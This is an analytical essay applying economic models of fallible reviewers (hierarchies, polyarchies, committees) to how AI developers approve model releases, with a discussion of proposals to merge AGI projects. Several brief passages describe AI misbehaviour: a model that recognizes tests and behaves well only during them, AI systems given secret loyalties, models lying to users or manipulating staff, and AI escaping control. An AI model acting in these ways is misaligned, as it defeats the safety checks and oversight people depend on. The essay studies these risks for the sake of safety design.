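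The polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy whenever fewer than half of the projects are good. Around that point its lead per project is (1 − 2α)(1 − δ)², where α is the share of good projects and δ is a good project's value divided by the largest possible error. The lead changes sign when α is one half, however large the errors are. The 1984 paper gave the hierarchy's two offices the same cut-off. The 1985 revision found that different cut-offs were sometimes better, but the one-half result still held.

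### Larger losses and errors without limit

This result assumes that a bad project loses exactly what a good one gains. If a bad project loses h times as much and is no easier to recognize, the polyarchy does better whenever the total harm of the bad projects exceeds the total value of the good ones, which happens when the share of good projects is below h/(1 + h). At a harm ratio of 1,000, this threshold is about 99.9%.

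Larger losses on their own therefore strengthen the case for polyarchy, which is surprising after the argument for seven vetoes. This happens because each firm has a cut-off that excludes every bad project, so two strict firms never approve one, however terrible it would be.

Most ways of judging a project offer no such guarantee. Kretschmer and Jaspersen assume errors follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. In their model, a bad project can look arbitrarily good, so a higher cut-off makes wrongful approval rarer but doesn't rule it out.

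The next table shows how much this matters with 900 safe and 100 unsafe models and a harm ratio of 1,000. Both kinds of reviewer in it can produce the running example's 80% and 30% at some cut-off, but the table uses the cut-offs that work best for each structure.

| Structure | Error between −2 and 2 | Normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy of two | 675 safe, 0 unsafe; net 675 | 5 safe, 0.004 unsafe; net 1.5 |
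| Hierarchy of two | 450 safe, 0 unsafe; net 450 | 38 safe, 0.02 unsafe; net 17 |

When errors are normally distributed, the hierarchy does more than ten times as well. A firm that can release a model on its own must wait for an extraordinarily good result, which safe models rarely produce. Two moderately good results from independent reviewers are stronger evidence and much more common.

The one-half result can fail even when gains and losses are equal. If 400 of 1,000 projects are good and the same reviewers have normal errors, the hierarchy nets about 207 and the polyarchy about 193, the reverse of their order in the earlier table. In *Project evaluation and organizational form*, Gehrig, Regibeau and Rockett (2000) also disagree with Sah and Stiglitz, finding that when reviewers' cut-offs are fully adjustable, the better structure depends on the curvature of the model's functions.

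Safety testing for AI seems closer to the normal case, or worse. A strict cut-off protects the public only if unsafe models can't get the best scores. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them could score as highly as any safe model, so no cut-off would exclude it. Sah and Stiglitz's result therefore gives little support for having competing developers when the danger is a model of that kind, and more when tests can reliably rule a danger out.

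### The selection externality

Independent firms also choose the wrong cut-offs from society's point of view, because each maximizes its own profit and ignores how its choices affect which projects reach its rival. Sah and Stiglitz call this the selection externality. It arises even if the firms are identical, have the same information and harm nobody outside the industry.

In the example with 700 good projects, both firms choose the lenient cut-off and together earn 475. If one switched to the strict cut-off, the other would still accept every good project, but the pair would accept only 150 bad ones instead of 225, raising their joint profit to 550. Neither firm switches, because its own profit would fall from about 238 to 175 as its rival took many of its good projects.

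When two firms screen projects independently, each counts a good project it approves as a gain, even if the other would have approved it anyway. Society gains only if the other firm would have refused the project, and projects that the other firm would refuse are worse than average. Sah and Stiglitz's equations imply that both firms are therefore too lenient, even though they are stricter than the offices of a hierarchy.

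Competing AI developers would have this problem even if they had to pay for all the harm they caused, and racing could make it worse. A merger would remove the externality, since one organization would own all the projects. A regulator could also reduce it without merging the developers, by imposing a stricter common standard.

Competition has a partly offsetting effect on how much effort firms put into review. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a more accurate firm wins good projects that its rival would otherwise have taken, so firms overestimate the return to careful review. That could be good if review also protects the public, but Sah and Stiglitz found no general answer to which structure reviews more accurately.

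### Who appoints the reviewers?

The models so far assume that all reviewers are equally able. *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) models managers who differ in ability and choose their successors. A good manager picks a good successor with probability q1, and a bad manager does so with the lower probability q2. In a centralized organization, the head chooses the next head and all the subordinates. In the most decentralized arrangement, each manager chooses one successor.

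The long-run share of good managers is the same in both, q2 / (1 − q1 + q2). If q1 is 0.8 and q2 is 0.4, two-thirds of managers are good. The two differ in how often they have good and bad managers at the same time.

| Who appoints | All reviewers good | All reviewers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, each choosing a successor | 44% | 11% |
| Two reviewers, one head choosing both | 48% | 15% |
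| Seven reviewers, each choosing a successor | 6% | 0.05% |
| Seven reviewers, one head choosing all | 14% | 0.9% |

When one head appoints every reviewer, an entirely good team and an entirely bad team both become more likely, because heads appoint people of similar ability to their own. With seven reviewers, an entirely bad team is about twenty times as likely under one head as under separate appointments. A single AGI project whose leader appoints every reviewer is therefore riskier than the average quality of its staff suggests.

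Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how the reviewers' decisions combine. Sah and Stiglitz show that centralization lowers expected output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raises it if each adds more. If seven people hold vetoes over a release, one good reviewer may be enough to stop an unsafe model, so the main danger is that all seven are bad, which is much rarer with separate appointments. If seven developers can each release a model alone, one bad reviewer may be enough to cause a disaster, and safety requires all seven to be good. Separate appointments reduce the chance of having seven good reviewers from 14% to 6%.

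The result therefore supports separately appointed vetoes more strongly than separate developers. A merged project could get most of the benefit if different institutions chose its reviewers and its chief executive couldn't replace them.

Supporters of centralization can reply that when so much depends on a few people, society will choose them more carefully. Sah discusses this argument as it applies to governments, using imperial China's examination system as one example. Sah answers that candidates learn to pass the selection process, that the process changes more slowly than the qualities a society needs, and that nobody can fully foresee what those qualities will be. A larger group of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with the right qualities. Sah also points out that a bad ruler can damage a country long after leaving power, so good and bad periods may not cancel out.

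### Rivals as watchdogs

Davidson and Hadshar make the fullest case against merging AGI developers, in the note Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They ask what would happen if the United States merged all western AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They don't use the hierarchy and polyarchy models, and little of their argument concerns safe models that a single project would wrongly reject.

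They argue instead that rivals make one another behave better. Competing developers have the technical knowledge to recognize malpractice at another company and a reason to expose it. They may also scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. In the model, rivals might lower p2, each developer's chance of approving an unsafe AI system, but they don't gain a veto over one another's releases.

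Competition also tempts developers to move faster by neglecting safety. Davidson and Hadshar don't know which effect would be larger, but they think the government could restrain harmful racing without merging the developers. They add that teams inside a single project might race one another too.

A merger's effect on the race with China is also unclear. It would pool the computing power of American companies, which might increase their lead and give them time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by centralizing its own development, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and lost innovation might slow the American project, and a government that created it to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

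The effect on security is similarly mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar think its models would be harder to steal, but don't know whether thefts would become rarer.

Their deciding concern is the concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, closer ties to the government, and no competitor forcing it to sell its best models to the public. A small group inside it could more easily give its AI systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases toward that group's interests, because fewer outside experts could discover them. At worst, the group could use the systems to seize permanent control of the country.

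A charter could limit these dangers by setting up checks and balances or by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its charter. A company with competitors has to offer customers something worth buying to stay in business, but a monopoly that offers access only because a policy requires it could end that access by changing the policy.

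Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but they stress that this is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident of the opposite. They think how well projects are designed matters more than how many there are. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher figure could change their conclusion.

### Objections to their note

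In the forum discussion of the note, one commenter argued that the conclusion rests entirely on that low probability, because if AI systems are likely to escape human control, it matters less which humans the project would have empowered. An author replied that a merger might still be a mistake, since it could intensify the race with China and so make an AI takeover more likely. The author added that some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

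Another commenter thought the note had underestimated the security advantage of a single project, because a thief facing several developers needs to break into only one. Suppose the thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a merged project. If dividing the effort among three developers cuts the chance against each to 33%, the chance of at least one success is still about 70%. This calculation supports a merger only if the three developers have comparable models and their defenses fail independently. An author replied that each developer just needs to be secure enough, and expected the US government to be able to provide strong security for two to five projects.

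Several people pointed out that one project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree to a pause, and that a project that noticed early signs of scheming could study them before continuing. An author agreed that stopping might be a lot easier with one project. Someone else expected a merger to slow AI development massively and saw this as an advantage. The note had treated bureaucracy only as a threat to the American lead. An author accepted that the delay might also give researchers time to solve alignment, but preferred competent safety work to indiscriminate slowness.

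The commenter who compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn also considered the reply that one responsible company could help everyone. Such a company might share a reliable alignment method, demonstrate that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, or develop safety practices that others could afford to copy. The commenter gave these achievements a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the catastrophic risk if they happened, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The author thought that for the next few years one good developer would help more than one bad developer would harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman.

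The commenter and the author returned to the subject after several companies released models that blatantly lied to users. The commenter observed that customers had complained but used the models anyway, which was some evidence against relying on consumer pressure. The author agreed, but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better. Other conversations had also made the author more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but added that two were probably better than six.

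The running example shows how much competition would have to improve each developer's review to justify this view on safety grounds alone. One developer with a single reviewer releases 30% of unsafe models, two independent developers release 51%, and six release 88%. For two developers to release no more unsafe models than one, competition would have to cut each developer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 30% to about 16%. With six developers, it would have to cut that chance to about 6%.

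## The case for committees and mixed structures

How many unsafe models a developer releases depends on how it reviews them, and it has more options than requiring approval from just one reviewer or from all seven. It could appoint five reviewers and release a model whenever four of them approve. On this third view, neither a hierarchy nor a polyarchy is usually best, and an organization should choose its approval rule to suit the projects it faces and the harm they could do. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* (Christensen and Knudsen, 2010) generalizes this idea. It analyzes the full range of structures between the two extremes and proves how to arrange a given number of fallible people to make the organization as reliable as possible. The paper is aimed at banks, purchasing departments and military intelligence, and it shows how a bank could use the method.

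### How many approvals to require

In a committee, all n members review every project, and it goes ahead if at least k of them approve. If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of acceptance is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Setting k equal to n gives pⁿ, the hierarchy's formula, and setting k to 1 gives the polyarchy's, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

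To find the best k, consider what a project with exactly j approvals is worth. Each approval multiplies the odds that the project is good by q = p1/p2. Each refusal multiplies them by r = (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is less than 1. With β = (1 − α)h/α, as before, the project is worth accepting if qʲrⁿ⁻ʲ is at least β. The best k is the smallest number of approvals that meets this test, so

qᵏ rⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β ≥ qᵏ⁻¹ rⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

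Sah and Stiglitz derived this condition in 1988. In the running example, q is still 8/3 and r is 2/7. The odds that a model is safe start at nine to one. After five reviewers vote, the odds are about 1,214 to one if all five approve, 130 to one if four do, 14 to one if three do, and 1.5 to one if only two do. The odds must exceed the harm ratio, so a ratio of 10 requires three approvals, a ratio of 100 requires four, and a ratio of 1,000 requires all five.

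| Rule | Safe models released (of 900) | Unsafe models released (of 100) | Net value, harm ratio 10 | Net value, harm ratio 100 | Net value, harm ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 900 | 83 | +68 | −7,420 | −82,293 |
| 2 of 5 | 894 | 47 | +422 | −3,824 | −46,284 |
| 3 of 5 | 848 | 16 | +685 | −783 | −15,460 |
| 4 of 5 | 664 | 3.1 | +633 | +356 | −2,414 |
| 5 of 5 | 295 | 0.24 | +292 | +271 | +52 |

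Requiring one approval too few causes a much larger loss than requiring one too many. At a harm ratio of 100, the losses are 1,139 units for one too few and 85 for one too many. At a ratio of 10, they are 263 and 52. Since nobody knows the harm ratio for AI releases, this is a reason to choose the higher number of approvals when in doubt.

### When a majority is enough

Suppose reviewers are as likely to refuse a good project as to approve a bad one. One refusal then cancels one approval, so only the margin between them matters. Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best if β is also 1, meaning that a project picked at random is worth nothing on average. If β is above 1 and the reviewers are lenient, the best rule requires at least a majority. If β is below 1 and they are harsh, it requires at most a bare majority. The reviewers in the running example are lenient, so the best rule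 there requires at least a majority at any harm ratio above 9.

As reviewers become more accurate, the best approval rule moves toward a simple majority, at least when the two kinds of error are equally likely. With five reviewers and a harm ratio of 1,000 again, the best rule is unanimity if each reviewer errs 25% of the time, at least four approvals if each errs 5% of the time, and a simple majority if each errs 0.5% of the time. Someone who expects safety testing to become very accurate can therefore accept a much looser approval rule than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about how much damage an unsafe model would do.

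### Larger committees can tolerate dissent

Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should rise more slowly than the membership. If the two kinds of error are equally likely, the number required should rise by one for every two new members, whatever the harm ratio.

At a harm ratio of 1,000, adding an eighth reviewer to the seven-layer hierarchy lowers its net value from 167 to 144 if every reviewer has a veto. If approval requires only seven of the eight reviewers, the net value rises to 324. The next table gives the best rule for several committee sizes at the same harm ratio.

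| Members | Best rule | Safe models released (of 900) | Unsafe models released (of 100) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 295 | 0.24 | +52 |
| 7 | 7 of 7 | 189 | 0.02 | +167 |
| 8 | 7 of 8 | 453 | 0.13 | +324 |
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 610 | 0.16 | +451 |
| 15 | 11 of 15 | 752 | 0.07 | +685 |
| 20 | 14 of 20 | 822 | 0.03 | +796 |
| 25 | 17 of 25 | 858 | 0.01 | +848 |

Twenty reviewers will on average produce four refusals for a safe model and fourteen for an unsafe one, so a few refusals are only weak evidence of danger. If each reviewer had a veto, the committee would reject nearly all safe models. In the running example, a tenfold increase in the harm ratio adds only about one approval to the number required, so the required share of approvals approaches 56% as the committee grows, however high the ratio is.

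The argument for seven vetoes therefore supports requiring strong evidence before a release, but unanimity is an inefficient way to get that evidence when more reviewers are available. All these figures again assume that reviewers err independently. If one unsafe model in a hundred fooled every reviewer, that model alone would do 1,000 units of harm, more than the net value in any row.

### Chains inside parallel units

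Real organizations often combine the two pure forms. A market economy is roughly a polyarchy whose members are hierarchies, since firms decide independently of one another but a project has to pass several offices within each firm. In their 1985 paper on human fallibility, Sah and Stiglitz considered m parallel units with n layers each. At least one unit accepts a project with probability

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

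In the running example, two parallel units, each with two layers of review, together accept 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones. A single reviewer accepts 80% and 30%, so the combination makes fewer errors of both kinds. The second layer in each unit rejects some of the bad projects that the first accepted, and each unit accepts some of the good projects that the other rejected. The reverse arrangement, a chain of two stages with two parallel reviewers at each, also beats a single reviewer, accepting 92% of good projects and 26% of bad ones.

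Sah and Stiglitz showed that if costs depend only on the number of managers, it is better to split a very long hierarchy into shorter parallel ones. At a harm ratio of 1,000, a chain of fourteen reviewers has a net value of only about 40, because it releases barely 4% of safe models. Two parallel chains of seven have a net value of 294.

A committee of the same fourteen people does better still, with a net value of 617 if it requires ten approvals. Two parallel chains treat projects with the same number of approvals differently, depending on who gave them. With two chains of two, for example, a project with two approvals goes ahead if both came from the same chain but stops if they came from different ones. If all reviewers are equally able and their errors are independent, this distinction is arbitrary. A committee can accept all projects with two approvals if they are worth having on average,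 or reject them all if they aren't. Parallel chains can still make sense because they need fewer reviews. For a thousand projects, two chains of two need about 2,450, while a committee of four whose members vote at the same time needs 4,000.

### Perfect screening and its price

An organization can repeat the combination of two chains of two, treating each group of four reviewers as one reviewer. Sixteen people then accept 94% of good projects and 5.8% of bad ones. With 64 people the figures are 98.7% and 0.7%, and with 256 they are 99.9% and 0.009%. This arrangement works only if p1 is above about 0.618 and p2 is below it. If reviewers are very harsh or very lenient, the organization needs a different number of layers and units, but some arrangement will work as long as p1 is greater than p2.

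The idea comes from engineering. In lectures given in 1952 and published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician von Neumann (1956) considered machines whose every part sometimes fails. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, explain the problem using circuits whose logic gates sometimes give the wrong output. Enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed how enough poor relays, which are electrically operated switches, can make a reliable circuit.

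Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that these elaborate designs are not special, because they reach perfection only with unlimited components. A simple committee also approaches perfect decisions as it grows, if the required share of approvals lies between p2 and p1. By the law of large numbers, about 80% of a very large committee will approve any good project and about 30% will approve any bad one, so a threshold of 56% separates them.

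The cost of reviewing keeps organizations from approaching perfection. In the running example, a polyarchy of any size needs fewer than 1.5 reviews per candidate, because most candidates are soon approved. A hierarchy of any length needs fewer than 4.7. A committee needs one review per member for every candidate. If each review costs 1% of what a safe model brings in, enlarging the committee from 20 to 25 members adds 52 units of value per thousand candidates and costs 50, so enlarging it further is hardly worthwhile.

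Delay counts against hierarchies, where it is longest. Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, adds that one malfunctioning office in a hierarchy can hold up everything. Twenty reviews seem cheap for an AI release that could do enormous harm, but finding twenty qualified people whose judgments are independent of one another would probably be harder than paying them.

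Simple organizations are common even though designed rules do so well. Sah and Stiglitz suggested that a simple structure may cope better with change, whereas a complex one that suits one mix of projects may do badly with another. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001), however, introduces a measure of how robust the best structure is to changes in size, and concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. The running example fits that conclusion. With five reviewers, a polyarchy is best only if a bad project does less than about 16% as much harm as a good one does good, and unanimity is best only if it does more than 130 times as much. Between those thresholds, the best rule requires two, three or four approvals.

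*The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If decisions are costly and the designer optimizes the number of reviewers, the structure and each reviewer's criterion for approval together, only a hierarchy or a polyarchy can be best. The right criterion then depends only on the reviewers' expertise. It varies with the structure, as it did for Sah and Stiglitz's two firms and two offices, only when something keeps the designer from choosing the best size or rule. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern designers with different powers. The people who write a project's charter can choose how many reviewers it has and how many must approve, but they can't easily set how strict each reviewer will be. Committee rules therefore seem the better guide for them.

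### Must a single project do at least as well?

A supporter of merging AGI developers could argue that a single project can adopt whichever of these rules is best, so it can never do worse than separate developers. Sah and Stiglitz answered the same claim, that a hierarchy can always decentralize, by pointing out that this requires a binding commitment not to intervene. If "hierarchy" means an organization that can take any form, then it is better by definition, as they added in a footnote to their 1985 revision of the main paper, but that does not settle which form it should take.

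The revelation principle in economics is a more formal version of the objection. It holds that a central office can reproduce the results of any division of authority if everyone reports what they know and then follows instructions. According to Mookherjee's *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006), the principle applies only if complex contracts, communication and information processing take no time or resources, the people involved don't collude, and the designer can commit to the arrangement. Sah and Stiglitz's model violates the communication condition because its reviewers can report only yes or no, and a project whose leaders can rewrite its rules violates the commitment condition.

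Leaders may also dislike giving up decisions. Dessein and Holden (2021) model managers who get a private benefit from deciding things themselves. Such managers may keep a decision even when a subordinate is better informed, and the problem is worst at the top of the organization. A project that is free to decentralize may therefore never do so.

Letting a leader overturn a committee's decisions can make unsafe releases more or less likely, depending on which decisions the leader can overturn. Suppose a committee requires four approvals out of five and so releases 3.1% of unsafe models. If a chief executive who judges no better than the members can overturn its refusals, that share rises to 32%, about the same as if the chief executive decided alone. If the chief executive can overturn only approvals, the share falls to 0.9% because this adds one more veto, though the project also releases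 fewer safe models. A charter meant to prevent unsafe releases should therefore stop leaders from overturning refusals, but it can safely let them overturn approvals.

### A board for a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a charter might look if the US government took over AGI development, without taking a position on whether centralization would be wise. The project's main reviewer would be a civilian-led board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board authority to approve or forbid the training of larger models and the use of new models within the project.

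Binding authority is essential to the design. A panel of four physicists advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on the use of nuclear weapons, but they weren't full members and the committee didn't have to follow their recommendations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has somewhat more power today, since the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations, but the department can reject them. In the approval model, an adviser whose refusal others can ignore doesn't count as a layer. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore prefers the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding policy. An act of Congress would supply some of the commitment that Sah and Stiglitz thought necessary, because the project's leaders couldn't repeal it.

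The board would vote at a series of checkpoints, which could come before and after the main stage of training, before any use inside the project, and whenever a model is to receive more data, computing power or access to other systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. For decisions that are less risky and easy to reverse, such as approving a new evaluation technique, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority. Sah and Stiglitz's condition supports this distinction, since a mistake that the board can undo has a lower harm ratio, and a lower ratio calls for fewer approvals.

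Suppose the board has five members with the running example's skill, and a supermajority means four. One vote passes 74% of safe models and 3.1% of unsafe ones. At a harm ratio of 1,000, this leads to a large net loss. A second vote with independent errors would cut these shares to 54% and 0.09% and produce a net gain of about 395 per thousand candidates, more than twice what seven vetoes achieve. But if the same five people looked at the same evidence twice, they would probably repeat their mistakes, and the second vote would add little. How much extra checkpoints help therefore depends on whether each one brings new evidence, such as tests that researchers could run only after training.

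A safety case can also contain more information than the yes-or-no judgment in the original model. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so board members could weigh a small doubt differently from a serious one. However, Hastings-Woodhouse warns that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. If the board applied the standard strictly, it could refuse nearly everything for a while, including safe models.

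### A right to halt is a veto

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of staff stop a training run immediately if they suspected extreme and imminent danger, and the US president could order a halt too. In the model, a rule that lets anyone halt a project is the same as one that requires everyone's approval, since the project continues only if nobody objects. This is true even though the rule might look like decentralization because it gives power to people at the bottom of the organization.

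In their 1985 revision, Sah and Stiglitz worked through the case of two reviewers who each approve a project with probability p. If a project goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, the first reviewer stops it with probability 1 − p. The second stops it with probability p(1 − p), the chance that the first approves it and the second doesn't. These add up to 1 − p², so the project goes ahead with probability p², as in a two-layer hierarchy. A project that stops only if both reviewers veto it has the same chance of going ahead as in a polyarchy.

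A right to halt is equivalent to a required approval only if coordination takes no time or effort. An office whose approval is required can stop a project by doing nothing, but someone with a right to halt must get a message through in time. Hastings-Woodhouse deals with this by naming one contact who carries out every halt and stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.

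If every halt were final, a large staff would stop most runs, safe or unsafe, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Suppose any of 200 employees can halt a run, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly halting a safe one. Only 13% of safe runs would finish. If each also had an independent 2% chance of halting an unsafe run, 1.8% of unsafe runs would still finish.

The proposal avoids this by making staff halts temporary. The employee would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour, and a credible concern would reach the board within several more. Training would resume only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If the board judges as before, 77% of safe runs and 4.8% of unsafe runs would continue. The project would complete almost six times as many safe runs as it would if halts were final, and less than three times as many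 unsafe ones. Temporary halts bring in a careful reviewer when someone is worried, without giving everyone a permanent veto. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line while others deal with the problem.

Someone who wanted to slow the project could abuse even temporary halts by repeatedly pretending to be worried. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting employees only request a pause, with the compliance or risk monitoring team required to review each request quickly. That would be safe enough if dangerous behavior developed over days, but not if an AI system could escape control within hours or minutes. Because experts disagree about whether this could happen, Hastings-Woodhouse treats an immediate right to halt as the most cautious policy. To limit sabotage, longer pauses would need senior approval.

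## Do real organizations make the mistakes the model predicts?

The results so far are calculations about hypothetical reviewers. Real reviewers argue, defer to their bosses and copy one another, and these habits could easily outweigh the effect of an approval rule. The model is hard to test because organizations seldom keep records of the projects they turned down. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, got around this problem by studying mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks and other assets. The study was the first large-sample test of Sah and Stiglitz's model.

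A stock that a fund decides against still has a price, so anyone can see afterwards whether the fund should have bought it. American funds also have to report their holdings every quarter. Csaszar followed 609 of them for ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007. They made 153,457 purchases in that time.

### Fund managers as reviewers

Csaszar learned how each fund made decisions from one-page reports by Morningstar, an investment research firm whose analysts regularly meet fund managers. Of the funds, 324 had a single manager each. Another 52 were decentralized, meaning that their several managers each bought stocks independently. In one of them, three outside firms each chose ten stocks. Csaszar classed the remaining 233 as centralized, meaning that all the managers had to agree on a purchase. In one of these, a seven-person team vetted every decision.

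When a report named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they decided by consensus, so some of the 233 funds may have worked another way. A research assistant coded the funds separately and agreed with Csaszar on 96% of them. This shows the coding was consistent, but it doesn't test the assumption.

The study then measured each fund's mistakes. A fund's candidates were all the stocks it had held in the last seven quarters, and a candidate was good if it returned at least as much as the average candidate over the following quarter. It measured wrongful approvals by the losses on bad stocks the fund had bought, and wrongful rejections by the gains on good stocks the fund had not bought.

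These totals aren't comparable between a fund that buys five stocks and one that buys fifty. Csaszar therefore compared each fund with 100,000 portfolios of the same number of stocks, picked at random from the same candidates. A fund's error score is how many standard deviations its error is above or below the average for those random portfolios.

| | Centralized (233 funds) | One manager (324 funds) | Decentralized (52 funds) |
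|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought per quarter | 15.9 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Wrongful rejection score | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Wrongful approval score | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.28 |

All three of the model's predictions held. Decentralized funds bought more stocks than centralized funds, missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones. Their wrongful approval score was 0.146 to 0.184 higher and their wrongful rejection score 0.150 to 0.172 lower, depending on which other features of the funds Csaszar controlled for. These differences were statistically significant. Funds with one manager fell between the other two groups on both errors, as the model predicts, but they weren't clearly distinguishable from centralized funds in the data.

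Csaszar puts the difference in the number of stocks bought at 30 to 50%, which seems too low. The plain averages differ by 64%. The regressions use the logarithm of the number bought, so their coefficients of 0.544 to 0.647 correspond to 72 to 91% more stocks.

Neither structure made better decisions overall. Csaszar estimates that cutting one error by 0.15 would raise a fund's annual return from 10% to about 11.3%, but decentralized funds lost on one error what they gained on the other. Each structure's two scores add up to roughly zero, the same as for stocks picked at random. In the model's terms, p1 was barely higher than p2. The funds had almost no skill at picking stocks, so their structure could change which mistakes they made but could do little to improve their decisions overall.

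### Quotas, volatile stocks and other explanations

Decentralized funds may buy more stocks for a simpler reason than the one in the model. A reviewer in Sah and Stiglitz's model approves whatever looks good enough, whereas a fund manager has a sum of money to invest. If three firms must each choose ten stocks for a fund, the fund will buy about thirty, even if no firm would have approved a stock that another had rejected.

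The error scores are also harder to interpret than they look, because Csaszar compared each fund with random portfolios of the same size. When the number of stocks is fixed, a fund that buys more good ones must buy fewer bad ones. It can therefore have larger losses than the random portfolios but smaller missed gains only if its winners rise more than usual or its losers fall more.

Suppose six candidate stocks return −5%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 3% and 4%. A random choice of three contains, on average, 4 points of losses and misses 4 points of gains. A fund that buys the three that moved most, returning −5%, 3% and 4%, takes 5 points of losses but misses only 1 point of gains. So the scores could mean only that decentralized funds bought more volatile stocks. The model's mechanism may still be the cause, since stocks that managers disagree about are probably volatile, and a consensus rule would screen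 them out. But the pattern would be the same if the managers of decentralized funds had a greater taste for risk.

Csaszar partly answers this. Structure had no detectable effect on the funds' mistakes in selling stocks, though a general trait such as a taste for risk should have affected those too. In interviews, managers said they choose purchases deliberately but sell almost automatically, for example when a price falls below a set level. It makes sense that the approval rule would matter only for decisions that people review.

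The data have other limits. Csaszar could observe each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, after the last of the purchases. This is a minor problem, because fewer than 1% of funds seem to change structure in a year. A bigger problem is that the sample had only 52 decentralized funds. Structure and the controls together explain at most 2.4% of the variation in either type of error, though Csaszar expected a low figure because stock returns are so unpredictable. Funds chose their own structures, so the decentralized ones may have differed in ways the controls missed. Csaszar also dropped committees with a rule between one approval and unanimity, which made up less than 1% of funds, so the study doesn't test whether requiring four approvals out of five works as well as the arithmetic suggests.

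Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia later compared American stock funds run by teams with and without a lead manager. Institutional Investor reported that the teams with a lead manager earned 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points less a year. They also held more diversified portfolios, with slightly more exposure to the whole market and less to particular companies. The researchers call these teams hierarchical, but a lead manager who makes the final decision is closer to a single reviewer with advisers than to a chain of vetoes. A team without one might require consensus or let each member buy alone. The result therefore isn't evidence that polyarchies invest better, and it fits poorly with Csaszar's finding that total error was the same under every structure.

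In other companies too, the number of reviewers can be much larger than the number of effective vetoes. At Procter & Gamble, according to a source that Csaszar cites, a new product proposal often went through more than 40 reviews before it reached the chief executive. If each of 40 reviewers could veto a proposal and independently passed 80% of good ones, only about one good proposal in 7,500 would survive. Procter & Gamble does launch new products, so most of these reviews must have approved nearly everything or asked for changes instead of refusing.

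### Four reviews before Challenger

Heimann (1993) applied this way of thinking to NASA in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, comparing the agency's decisions before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. Heimann extended Martin Landau's work on redundancy in government to cover both kinds of error.

Early spaceflight offers some evidence that extra reviews prevent accidents. According to ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, systems engineering and its design reviews generally reduced system failures when they were introduced in the 1950s and 1960s. Engineers began using backup components and environmental testing in the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reviews. The reviews also raised costs, and NASA later cut back on them.

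A shuttle launch had to pass four levels of Flight Readiness Review, each deliberately adversarial. About 150 people took part in the one led by the director of Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the solid rocket boosters. If the four levels had acted as independent vetoes like those in the running example, they would have let through fewer than 1% of unsafe launches. But the sociologist Vaughan (2024) reports in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that the reviews rarely delayed a launch because of a technical problem.

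An O-ring, a seal in a joint of one of the boosters, failed on Challenger. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, but they found damage after a flight in 1981. They thought they had fixed the cause, and they found no damage after the next flight. When damage reappeared, their tests indicated that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed, so they classed the design as an acceptable risk. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage, each time with a more sophisticated analysis. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

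The higher levels of review strengthened the engineers' belief. If reviewers found a problem, the engineers fixed it before the next level, so they had more data to support launching when they got there. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information and analysis. If four reviewers all repeat the same verdict, they provide no more protection than one.

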